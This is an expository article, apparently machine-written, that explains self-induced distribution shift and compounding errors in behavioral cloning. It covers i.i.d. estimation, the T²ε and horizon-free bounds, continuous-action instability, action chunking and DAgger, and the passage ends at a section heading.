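# Self-induced distribution shift: how learning from one's own actions differs from learning from a fixed dataset

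## Fixed data and self-gathered data

Self-induced distribution shift is a change in a learning system's data caused by the system's own behavior. In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by adjusting a set of numbers, its parameters, to fit examples. In supervised learning, the most familiar form, people collect the examples and attach the right answers before training begins, and nothing the program does can alter them. A program that sorts photographs receives the same photographs whatever labels it gives them. But when a program steers a car or plays a video game, each of its choices helps determine the situation it faces next, so when its behavior changes during training, its data change too.

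Programs that act usually learn either by imitation, copying an expert's recorded choices, or by reinforcement, adjusting their behavior to collect more of a numerical reward. Both fields borrow heavily from supervised learning, whose methods assume that the learner's actions don't affect the data it sees. Programs that act violate this assumption.

### The i.i.d. assumption

Examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each one is drawn separately from the same fixed probability distribution. Independence means that one example gives no information about the others. Identical distribution means that the distribution stays the same throughout training and between training and testing.

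The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* distinguishes training error from generalization error. Training error is a model's average loss (a score for how wrong each prediction is) over the examples it trained on. Generalization error is its expected loss over the whole distribution, or the average it would get on an endless stream of new examples. Nobody can compute generalization error directly, but under the i.i.d. assumption the average loss over a sample estimates it, so past performance is evidence about future performance.

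Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates how many examples are needed to estimate the error rate of a classifier that was not tuned on them. The uncertainty of the estimate shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. About 10,000 examples are enough to estimate the true error rate within one percentage point with 95% confidence. That figure uses a large-sample approximation, while Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for finite samples, gives about 15,000. Neither number depends on the size of the model or the difficulty of the task.

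Error on the training examples is a less reliable guide to error on new data, because the model was fitted to those examples. Large neural networks are flexible enough to memorize their training set, so they can reach zero training error and still do no better than chance on new examples. Theorems bound the gap between training error and error on new data for simpler classes of model, but for neural networks they typically require far more data than is needed in practice. Engineers therefore measure error on examples held out of training. This check becomes less reliable when they keep choosing new models based on the same held-out results, because the choice of model then depends on those examples.

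### States, policies and the distribution d_π

Keeping a car on a road is a convenient example of a task in which the program acts. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small neural network to do this in the CARLA driving simulator.

The state is everything about the car and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as the car's position in the lane, its heading, its speed and the bend ahead. Kieto's network receives camera images, laser-scanner readings, speed data and points along the lane in place of the full state. The action is a setting of throttle, brake and steering. The policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Here the policy is the network, and its 1.36 million parameters, θ, determine the rule. The horizon T is the number of steps in one episode of the task. Kieto's network acts 20 times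 a second, so a one-minute drive has a horizon of 1,200.

In reinforcement learning the environment also gives a reward at each step, perhaps 1 while the car is in its lane and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of these rewards over the episode. The sum often includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99 and 20 decisions a second, staying in lane five seconds from now counts about 37% as much as staying in lane now.

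Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write the probability of a whole drive as a product:

p(drive) = p₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The factor p₀ gives the probability of each starting state, and the factors p(s′ | s, a) describe how the world responds to an action. The policy π contributes a factor at every step, so changing it can change the probability of every later state, even if the road, the tires and the weather stay the same.

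The state distribution d_π summarizes this. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines it as the probability of each state, averaged over the T time steps, when π controls the system from the start. Loosely, it is the share of time the car spends in each state when π is driving. The total cost of an episode is then T times the average cost per step under d_π.

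A hypothetical driving task with two states shows how far d_π can shift. The car is either centered or near the edge of the road, and a gust pushes a centered car to the edge once in 100 decisions on average. At the edge, an expert's steering brings the car back to the center with probability one half at each decision. A learner matches the expert perfectly in the center, but at the edge it picks the expert's action only one time in ten and otherwise stays where it is. The expert therefore needs two decisions on average to recover, and the learner needs twenty. In the long run, the expert spends about 2% of the time near the edge and the learner about 17%.

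### Correlation and dependence

Acting breaks the i.i.d. assumption partly because successive states resemble each other. At 20 frames a second, each camera image is nearly the same as the one before it. Kieto's 236,882 training and validation windows, each five frames long, came from only 448 recordings totaling about 3.3 hours of driving, so they carry much less information than the same number of independent examples would. Kieto's validation data came from the later part of the same recordings, so the validation error measures how well the network does at new moments on familiar routes, not on new routes or maps.

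Data can also be correlated without an agent. Hourly temperature readings are correlated, even though the thermometer does not affect the weather. Recording for longer and shuffling the examples solves much of the problem, because the underlying distribution does not change.

The other difference is that the training distribution depends on the parameters being trained, and shuffling the samples does not remove this dependence. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example from a network trained to play video games from the screen image. While the network rates moving left as the best action, most of its training samples come from the left-hand side of the screen. If an update makes moving right the highest-rated action, the training distribution switches to the right-hand side. Mnih and colleagues warn that this feedback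 between updates and data can leave the parameters stuck in a poor solution or cause them to diverge.

Their remedy, experience replay, addresses both problems. The program stores its recent experience, up to the last million frames of a ten-million-frame run, and trains on random draws from it. Random draws break up runs of near-identical frames, and the store mixes the behavior of many past versions of the policy, so the training distribution changes more slowly. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treats the result as only approximately i.i.d. This seems right because the store keeps changing as the policy does, and it contains nothing from places where no past version went.

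### Two averages

The difference between a fixed dataset and a self-gathered one shows up in the objective itself. Take imitation, with ℓ as the loss for departing from the expert's action. Ordinary supervised learning on a dataset D of n recorded state-action pairs solves

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ), with every pair (sᵢ, aᵢ) fixed in D.

A learner that will have to drive needs a solution to another problem:

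minimize over θ: the expected value of ℓ(π_θ(s), expert's action in s), with s distributed as d_π for π = π_θ.

In the supervised objective, θ appears only in the loss. In the acting objective, it also determines the distribution over which the loss is averaged. By the product rule, the gradient of the acting objective therefore has two terms. The first improves choices in the states the car already visits, and the second steers the car towards states where the loss is low. Supervised learning has only the first term. Ross and colleagues point out that when the dynamics are unknown, the learner cannot compute d_π and can only sample from it by driving. The dependence of d_π on θ also makes the optimization non-convex even where the loss is convex in the policy, so the guarantees for convex problems no longer apply. Reinforcement learning has the same structure, but maximizes reward instead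 of minimizing loss.

On the two-state road, the learner disagrees with the expert in 90% of edge states and in no others. The expert spends 2% of its time at the edge, so the learner's error rate averaged over the expert's states is about 1.8%. Averaged over the learner's own states, it is 15%. A held-out set of expert recordings, however large, would only estimate the 1.8% figure, and using the 15,000 examples required by Hoeffding's inequality would only make that estimate more precise.

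The i.i.d. arithmetic still works in one case, when a fixed policy drives many separate episodes, each from a fresh random start. The episodes are then i.i.d., and 10,000 of them are enough to estimate the policy's crash rate to within a percentage point. The estimate holds only for that policy, because once θ changes, the episodes no longer come from the current policy.

How much this matters in practice varies. Ross and colleagues recall that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon. Kieto accordingly regards low validation loss as necessary but not sufficient for driving. The cloned policy nevertheless drove for hours without a collision on both training and held-out routes, though it was alone on the road and Kieto observed the runs without measuring them systematically. The recordings also began slightly off the lane center, with a small random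 error in heading, so the network had seen a few imperfect positions. An easy road and a little variety in the data may be enough to keep d_π close to the expert's distribution.

### Three gaps between data and policy

Researchers call data on-policy if they come from the policy being trained, and off-policy if they come from another policy, usually called the behavior policy or logging policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that "off-policy" means only that the two policies differ. Whether the difference does harm depends on coverage, meaning whether the logged data contain the actions that the learned policy would take. Logs from a cautious driver and a reckless one are both off-policy for a learner that drives at moderate speed, but a mixture of the two probably covers its choices better than either alone.

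The mismatch takes a different form in each of the main settings.

| Setting | Where the data come from | What the learned policy faces | What can close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | States that the expert visits | States that the learner visits | An expert who supplies the right action in the learner's states |
| Offline reinforcement learning (a fixed log, no further driving) | Actions that the logged drivers took | Actions that the learned policy prefers | No new data; the learner can only stay near the log |
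| Online reinforcement learning | Driving by yesterday's policy | Driving by today's policy | Fresh driving by today's policy |

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls the problem in imitation learning covariate shift. The learner drifts to the verge, where there are few recorded frames because the expert seldom went there. In offline learning, the problem is missing actions. A log may contain thousands of approaches to the same bend but none at full speed, and the learner must still estimate the value of taking it at full speed. Errors in such estimates are called extrapolation error. In online learning, the data are only out of date. If yesterday's policy kept to the left verge and today's keeps to the right, the stored frames show the wrong side of the road until the car has recorded new ones.

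*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes letting the learner gather its own data as the usual solution to the problems with fixed data. It also notes that every new batch then needs rewards or correct actions, which makes automatic scoring important. Driving badly in order to learn is also more dangerous on a street than in a simulator.

### Shift from inside and shift from outside

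A learner's data can also change for reasons unrelated to its own actions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which coined the term "auto-induced", gives the example of a crash-prediction program that is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. The program did not cause the snow. In the product formula for a drive, external shift like this changes the starting states or the world's response to an action, whereas self-induced shift changes only the factors that belong to π. One kind of shift can lead to the other, as when a policy with no training on ice skids into a ditch, a situation that is also missing from its training data.

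In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) find that researchers use "distributional shift" for several different mismatches. They propose reserving the term for a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the data: the starting states, the sensors, the hardware or software that executes the policy, the world's dynamics, or the reward. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, there is no shift, however much the scene changes, but a new rule that moves them two cells is a shift. Ordinary learning updates do not count, so the definition excludes all three gaps in the table. The narrower definition is useful because a robot that copes with its own changing habits may still fail on ice. Krueger and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any change in the distribution of inputs,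 and a shift can be self-induced only in this broader sense.

It can be hard to tell from the data alone whether the learner's updates or something external caused a shift. If a car records more and more frames of the road's edge, it may be steering worse, or the road may have narrowed. One way to check is to hold the policy fixed and keep driving. If the distribution keeps shifting, the cause is outside the learner's updates.

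Self-induced shift is also very often the purpose of training, since a driver that improves should end up in fewer ditches. Krueger and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning normally encourages such shift as a means to higher reward, while in theory the i.i.d. assumption excludes it from supervised learning. They also describe a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, the drivers brake and the predicted crashes do not happen, so the system has changed its own data for the better. However, improvement also leaves fewer examples of things going wrong in the data. On the two-state road, a learner that improves until it matches the expert goes from spending 17% of its time near the edge to 2%, and its newest data then contain as few examples of recovery as the expert's recordings did.

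## Compounding errors in behavioral cloning

Behavioral cloning uses supervised learning to imitate an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. The learner does not act until training is over, so it gets no practice in the states that its own mistakes lead to. One mistake can therefore make the next more likely, and this growth of mistakes over an episode is called compounding error. In theory, the growth ranges from none to exponential in the horizon T, depending on the task, the type of action and the set of policies available to the learner.

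### The T²ε bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the horizon. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost of an episode, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The proof is short if the expert always picks the same action in the same state. Imagine that the learner and the expert start in the same place and meet the same gusts. Until the learner's first mistake, the two drives are identical, so the learner is still in states from the expert's distribution. Let ε_t be the learner's error rate at step t on the expert's states. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is then at most ε_t. Nothing limits the learner's errors after that point, so the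 proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all the times at which the first mistake could happen gives

extra cost ≤ Σ_t ε_t × (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ_t ε_t = T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps that mistake can affect.

If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is ε × T(T + 1)/2, about half of T²ε. The lecture notes *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues, 2025) give ε × T(T − 1)/2 because they count only the steps after the mistake. The sum reaches the full T²ε when all the errors fall on the first step. A learner that gets the first step wrong in a fraction Tε of episodes, and makes no other mistakes on the expert's states, has an average error rate of ε, and each wrong first step can add T to the episode's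 total.

### A task with no way back

Bagnell and colleagues compare walking across a flat field, where a wrong step costs little, with walking along a narrow ridge, where it can be fatal. The ridge is easy to turn into a calculation. Let each step cost 0 until the learner's first mistake and 1 from then on, and let the learner err with probability ε at each step. The probability that it has fallen by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, so the expected cost of an episode is

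T − (1 − ε) × (1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ)/ε.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 4.9 at T = 100 and about 368 at T = 1,000. If the predictions were independent and each mistake affected only its own step, the totals would be 0.1 and 1. On the ridge, an episode ten times as long has 75 times the expected cost. The factor is below the 100 that quadratic growth would give because a learner that takes 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of falling at some point, and the cost of an episode cannot exceed T.

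Quadratic growth does not require a disaster. In an example that Matti Kääriäinen gave in 2006, a program predicts each symbol of a sequence from the one before it. Suppose that there are two symbols and that the sequence simply repeats the first one. In training, the program always receives the correct previous symbol, and it copies that symbol wrongly with probability ε. When it runs alone, it has to use its own previous output, so one slip makes every later symbol wrong until a second slip happens to reverse it. The prediction at step t is wrong if the number of slips so far is odd, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ)/2. The expected number of wrong symbols is therefore

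T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2,

which is close to T²ε/2 when Tε is small. Language models that write text from their own earlier output have the same structure, and the next section returns to them.

| Expected cost at ε = 0.001 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent predictions | 0.1 | 1 |
| Kääriäinen's sequence | 4.7 | 284 |
| The ridge | 4.9 | 368 |
| The T²ε bound | 10 | 1,000 |

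These examples show that no general bound based on ε alone can grow more slowly than quadratically in T. In many tasks, though, errors compound less. On the two-state road described earlier, the learner's error rate on the expert's states was about 1.8%, so for a drive of 1,000 decisions the bound allows about 17,600 extra steps near the edge, far more than the drive contains. The learner spends about 144 more steps there than the expert does. It always gets back to the center eventually, so each mistake has a limited effect and the total grows in proportion to T.

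### When the quadratic growth disappears

The T²ε bound takes the error rate ε as given and doesn't specify how small it becomes after training on n demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that accounting for this considerably changes the conclusions about compounding errors.

Let Π be the set of policies the learner can choose, |Π| their number, and R the largest possible total reward in an episode. In the older calculation, a learner that minimizes its mistakes on the recordings reaches an error rate of roughly log|Π|/n. The quadratic argument then converts this rate into a loss of reward of up to R × T × log|Π|/n. If each time step can earn up to 1, then R = T and this bound grows as T². Each of the two results is tight on its own. Longer demonstrations do not always reduce the error rate, because the time steps within an episode depend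 on each other.

Foster and colleagues showed that the two steps are not always tight in combination. They analyzed cloning with the logarithmic loss, or log loss, which adds up −log π(a | s) over all the recorded steps and so penalizes a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. Language models train on the same loss. If Π contains the expert's policy and the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ

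loss of reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The bound does not depend on the horizon. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 14% of R, whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof counts episodes instead of steps. Let ρ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an episode. Their trajectories are identical up to the first departure, so ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner is choosing the actions, and the shift from the expert's states to the learner's adds no error. An episode with a departure loses at most R. Each demonstration is an independent example of a whole episode, so ρ falls in proportion to 1/n.

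The ridge example shows how this fits with the earlier result. A learner with ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000 departs from the expert in 63% of episodes, and its loss is large. But training would be very unlikely to select such a policy, because five demonstrations would contain at least one disagreement with it more than 99% of the time, while the expert's own policy, which is also in Π, would have none. A small error rate spread evenly over long episodes is easy to detect.

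The bound can still depend on the horizon T through the size of the policy class Π. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to T, but it need not grow with T if the same network parameters choose every action. Foster and colleagues note that practically all empirical work on imitation learning uses parameters shared across steps.

| Growth of the bound with T, for a deterministic expert | Total reward capped at a constant | Reward of up to 1 at every step |
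|---|---|---|
| Same parameters at every step | None | Linear |
| Separate policy for each step | Linear | Quadratic |

If the expert randomizes, the result is weaker because the loss shrinks only as 1/√n. With rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy again grows as T² in the worst case, even with shared parameters. It grows linearly in T if no single action can change the expert's expected total reward by more than a constant.

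Log loss is not strictly necessary for a horizon-free guarantee. Counting mistakes gives a similar guarantee if all the candidate policies are deterministic and training finds one that matches every recorded action. If training stops short of a perfect fit, a learner that counts mistakes can have its remaining error multiplied by the horizon T, while the corresponding guarantee for log loss still doesn't depend on T.

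### Tests of the horizon-free result

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on four tasks. They gave the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, so that it could represent the expert's policy. In Walker2d, a task in the physics simulator MuJoCo where a stick figure walks by controlling its joints, they trained imitators on 5 to 500 demonstrations, at horizons of 50 to 500 steps. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same at every horizon. The imitator's shortfall was largely independent of the horizon. In the Atari game Beamrider, with horizons up to 300, it even shrank slightly as episodes grew longer. They suspect this is because a longer episode contains more recorded decisions.

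In the other two tasks, the shortfall grew with the horizon when the number of demonstrations was fixed. It grew slightly in a simple driving game, in which a car must dodge obstacles to reach a goal, and clearly in a language task, in which a small version of GPT-2 had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, because completing a longer string takes a more complicated policy and the learner has more to learn. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert network's weights, rose much more for brackets than for driving. The horizon-free result therefore applies to tasks that get longer without getting harder, but many real tasks get harder as they get longer.

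The choice of loss mattered less in practice than in the theory. Squared error, the usual alternative for continuous actions, performed about as well as log loss in Walker2d and the driving game, although it made progress harder to judge. In a Walker2d run with log loss, the loss on held-out demonstrations tracked the reward closely, but with squared error, policies with roughly the same held-out loss earned quite different rewards.

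### What "online cannot improve" assumes

Interactive methods such as DAgger let the learner act and ask the expert for corrections, and their error bounds grow only linearly with T when the expert can recover from a mistake with little loss of reward. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about Π, no online method can improve on cloning with log loss. Their proof uses a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which a wrong action reduces total reward by at most 1 if the expert takes over afterwards. In the worst case, any learner, online or offline, loses at least a constant times T/n, and cloning with log loss matches this rate.

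This result concerns the worst case over all policy classes, so an online method can still do much better on a particular class. Foster and colleagues give several examples. Interaction helps if the learner has a separate policy for each step. It also helps in a two-step task where the expert's first move follows a complicated pattern but a simple second move repairs any bad first move. An offline learner needs many demonstrations to copy the first move, while an interactive learner can ignore it and quickly learn the repair. In another task, a state the expert never visits reveals which of two candidate policies is the expert's. A learner that deliberately goes there can identify the expert after a few episodes. Cloning cannot use this state, and neither can DAgger, which does not explore on purpose.

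The claim also assumes that Π contains the expert. This assumption seems the most likely to fail outside a benchmark, since a given network probably cannot represent a human driver's policy exactly.

### Misspecification

A policy class is misspecified when it does not contain the expert's policy. Suppose the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε₀ of the expert's states. According to Foster and colleagues, a learner trained to minimize its number of mistakes can then lose up to about R × T × (log|Π|/n + ε₀) in reward, and this bound is tight. More demonstrations shrink the first term but not ε₀, so with rewards at every step, the loss again grows with T² regardless of the amount of data. Cloning with log loss keeps a horizon-free guarantee only if the class comes close to the expert by a stricter measure, which compares the probabilities of whole episodes.

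Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied a common case of misspecification. They trained an expert that could see the exact state of a simulated robot, then trained a learner to imitate it from only the last three observations. The learner may be unable to match the expert however long it trains, because it lacks some of the information the expert used. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps on three locomotion tasks: a running walker, a walking dog and a walking humanoid. Even after they scaled rewards by the horizon, the cloned policy's shortfall increased strongly with T, while the shortfall of policies trained with DAgger increased less.

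Foster and colleagues found almost no such increase in similar tasks where the policy class contained the expert. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental source of horizon dependence than a shortage of demonstrations. This seems plausible, and their use of squared error is unlikely to explain the difference, since Walker2d showed no horizon dependence with squared error either. But the conclusion rests on a comparison between two papers. An experiment with the same tasks and training method that changed only the learner's view of the state would be stronger evidence.

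Their theoretical model suggests that limited observation hurts the learner most when the state changes unpredictably. In the model, each observation identifies the true state, except that with probability δ it can be arbitrary. If the world is deterministic, a learner that remembers all its observations can combine them and soon identify the state, so the loss stays roughly proportional to δ regardless of episode length. If the state is redrawn at random at every step, old observations are useless, so the learner misjudges the state at a rate of about δ per step and, over a long enough episode, almost certainly departs from the expert at least once.

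### Continuous actions and exponential growth

Both the T²ε bound and the horizon-free bound depend on the learner exactly matching the expert's action most of the time. This is reasonable when the actions are words or choices such as "left" and "right". But a steering angle can take any value in a range, and steering 10.01 degrees when the expert steers 10 counts as a mistake. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can get within about 1/n of a smooth function after n examples and still have an expected error rate of 100% if only exact matches count. At that error rate (ε = 1), the T²ε bound gives no useful guarantee.

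The natural fix is to measure how far the learner's actions are from the expert's, instead of how often they differ. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors that are small by this measure can still grow exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physics is smooth and stable, meaning that disturbances die out exponentially both when nobody controls the system and when the expert does.

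The result covers learners that return simple policies, which are smooth, depend only on the current state, and are either deterministic or add random noise with the same distribution in every state. For a suitable family of systems, some algorithm achieves an error of about ε_n on the expert's states after n demonstrations, in every system of the family. Yet for any algorithm that returns simple policies, the family contains a system where the learned policy's error when it takes control for T steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ × ε_n, up to a ceiling set by how sharply the policy can bend. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 131 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200 steps.

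The core of the proof is a pair of systems that the learner cannot tell apart. Each system has two quantities, x and y, that the controller should bring to zero. Setting a free parameter in their construction to 0.2 gives these numbers:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x without control | 1.2x + 0.3y | −0.95x + 0.3y |
| Next y without control | −0.3x + 0.6y | 0.6y |
| Expert adds to x | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.95x − 0.3y |
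| Expert adds to y | 0.3x | 0 |

Suppose that in the demonstrations x always starts at zero. In both systems, the expert then adds −0.3y to x, which keeps x at zero, while y shrinks by 40% at each step. The recordings are identical, so the learner cannot tell which system it is in. They also contain no information about how the expert would respond if x were not zero.

To imitate the expert, the learner has to add −0.3y as well. This cancels the influence of y on x, which had kept x under control in System 1. The learner can then affect x only through a number a, its response to x itself. At each step, x is multiplied by 1.2 + a in System 1 and by −0.95 + a in System 2. Errors shrink in System 1 only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in System 2 only if it is between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges do not overlap. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes errors grow by 7.5% per step in both systems,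 which multiplies them by more than 1,300 over 100 steps.

To turn this into a theorem, Simchowitz and colleagues add a first move that is hard to learn exactly. The expert makes it perfectly, so x = 0 in its recordings, but the learner's version leaves x slightly away from zero. The argument also works for smooth nonlinear policies, because any smooth policy is almost linear close to zero.

Doing nothing would be safe, since both systems settle down if left alone, but it would imitate the demonstrations poorly. In simulations on a system of this kind, random actions led to lower final errors than any of the learned policies. The cloned policy also performed worse when run as training went on, even though its loss on held-out demonstrations fell. Held-out loss was incomplete evidence for Kieto's driving network, and here it can also be misleading.

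The theorem depends on the learner not knowing the physics. A learner that knew the physics could restrict itself to policies that keep the true system stable. The theorem is also a worst-case result. Foster and colleagues' Walker2d figure also takes continuous joint commands, but the error of their cloned policies did not grow over 500 steps.

### Ways out of exponential growth

A policy can escape the construction by breaking any of the conditions for being simple. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a state that is a single number. It grows by a known factor at each step and either always keeps its sign or always flips it, but the learner does not know which. A policy that alternates between the corrections for the two cases will soon use the right one and bring the state to zero. A policy that picks between them by tossing a coin also reaches zero quickly in most episodes,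 but in a few the error becomes very large.

Two popular methods in robotics break the conditions in similar ways. A diffusion policy generates each action by refining random noise in steps, so the amount and shape of its randomness can vary with the state. Action chunking means predicting a sequence of actions and carrying out several of them before observing the state again. In the simulations, diffusion policies had less compounding error than ordinary cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced it further. Roboticists usually justify diffusion policies by their ability to represent several ways of doing a task, but these results suggest that diffusion policies can help even when the expert does the task in only one way.

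More varied demonstrations can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are spread out in every direction and the expert keeps the system stable, the error of plain cloning grows only linearly with T. In the example of the two systems, a few demonstrations with x away from zero would show the learner which system it is in.

Compounding is worse if the system is unstable without control, like a pole balanced on a hand. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the error can then double at each step until it reaches a constant ceiling. This holds for any learner that sees only the expert's ordinary demonstrations, even one that uses randomness or remembers the whole episode. The proof needs a state with many dimensions, but the number of dimensions required grows only with the logarithm of T.

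Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning for Continuous Control*, prove general guarantees for two of these ways to avoid compounding errors. For systems that are stable without control, they show that a policy with long enough action chunks has an error, when it is in control, of at most a constant times its error on the expert's states, whatever the horizon. Actions within a chunk do not react to errors, so the system's own stability has time to shrink them. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system. The robot must carry out each chunk without observing the state, since predicting many actions and then replanning after each one does not give this protection.

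Zhang and colleagues warn that chunking is "not a silver bullet", because it relies on a system that is stable without control. Many robot arms come close to meeting this condition because the learned policy only chooses target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them and corrects disturbances.

For unstable systems, they instead change the data by adding random noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations as the machine carries them out, while recording the action the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small disturbances. Some demonstrations must stay clean, because the noise pushes trajectories away from the expert's normal path, and a policy trained only on noisy demonstrations can keep an error that more data does not remove. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, enough noise improved the cloned policy about as much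 as methods that return to the expert repeatedly, with only one round of data collection. Kieto's driving recordings, which started slightly off center, may have benefited from a mild version of the same effect.

### Turning continuous actions into discrete ones

Another way around the problem of exact matches is to make the actions discrete. Many large robot models divide the range of each joint command into bins and predict the bin, much as a language model predicts a word. Cao and Xie (2026) analyzed this practice, called quantization, in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*. With a finite set of actions, log loss works as it does in Foster and colleagues' analysis, and the number of demonstrations affects the loss in the same way. But rounding each action adds an error that more demonstrations cannot remove.

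Cao and Xie show that the damage from rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the rounded policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense, meaning that it assigns similar action probabilities in similar states. Ordinary smoothness, where the action itself changes gradually with the state, is not enough, as Simchowitz and colleagues' result would suggest.

The rounding method also matters. Simple binning guarantees a small rounding error for every possible action. Some systems instead learn their set of discrete actions from data, which guarantees a small error only on average over the expert's actions. Cao and Xie show that such a scheme can be accurate on the expert's data but break the smoothness condition, and the learner can then do very badly. As with cloning itself, a small average error on the expert's data doesn't ensure small errors once the learner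 leaves the expert's path.

### Does chunking work by reducing compounding error?

Action chunking clearly helps many robots, but not necessarily by limiting compounding error. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue for another explanation. Most robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames, while the people who demonstrate the tasks remember what they did earlier. For instance, a person may pause before inserting a part. A policy that sees only the current frame cannot tell how long the pause has lasted, but it can reproduce the pause if it carries out a whole sequence of actions without looking again.

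To test this, they trained diffusion policies that saw two frames and predicted 15 actions, and varied how many of those actions the robot carried out before replanning. In four simulated tasks, they compared demonstrations from an expert that used its memory with demonstrations from one that responded only to the current state, keeping the training and evaluation procedures the same. With the memoryless expert, performance fell almost steadily as the robot carried out more actions at a time, and replanning after every action worked best.

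Zeng and colleagues also tested the compounding-error explanation directly, on a simulated task of screwing a leg into a table. One of their interventions was a variant of DAgger, which adds expert corrections in states that the learner reaches. Interventions against compounding error changed the best number of actions much less than switching to a memoryless expert did. They conclude that compounding errors matter but are usually the weaker factor in their setting.

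Zhang and colleagues had reported the opposite on a difficult task of hanging up a tool. Their learner could observe the full state, and their expert was deterministic and used no memory, yet executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate considerably. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small number of demonstrations may have made compounding errors unusually large. They also point out that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only its successes may have made the demonstrations look as if they depended on the past.

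The two findings are compatible. Zhang and colleagues' theorem shows that chunking can prevent exponential growth when the conditions hold, and Zeng and colleagues' experiments, which used at least 200 demonstrations per task, suggest that this is often not the main benefit when data are plentiful. The two explanations lead to different advice. If memory is the issue, chunking has a serious drawback as a fix, because a robot that acts without new observations cannot react to a slipping part. Zeng and colleagues found that giving the policy a long enough history of observations removed the advantage of chunking, and the policies that replanned most often then performed best.

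## Correcting the learner on states it reaches itself

Another way to limit compounding errors is to let the learner act, then ask the expert what to do in the states the learner reached. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Developers of language models now use the same idea, with a stronger model as the expert.

### The DAgger procedure

DAgger works in rounds:

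1. The expert drives a few episodes, and the learner trains on the recordings. So far this is behavioral cloning.
2. The learner drives, and the program records the states it visits.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The program adds the labeled states to the data from all earlier rounds and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, N. The program keeps the policy that does best in validation.

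When the learner heads for the verge, the expert labels the state "steer back", but the car still goes to the verge. The dataset therefore collects the states that the learner's mistakes lead to, each paired with the expert's correction. On the two-state road, the learner's drives contain about eight times as many edge states as the expert's. Keeping the old data also matters, because an improved learner's newest drives would contain few examples of recovery.

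A poor early policy may spend its time in states that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert choose a fraction β of the actions during data collection, and shrink β each round. In their analysis, the recorded states count as the learner's own only when β is below about 1/T. With T = 1,000, β falls below this threshold in round 11 if it halves every round, and in round 67 if it shrinks by a tenth. The simplest version, in which the expert chooses the actions only in the first round, often worked best in practice.

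Before DAgger, Ross and Bagnell had proposed two interactive methods. The first trains a separate policy for each time step, on the states reached by the policies for earlier steps. It needs one training round per time step, so it is impractical for long tasks. The second, SMILe, returns a random mixture of all the policies it has trained, including the weak early ones, whereas DAgger returns a single deterministic policy.

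### The no-regret argument

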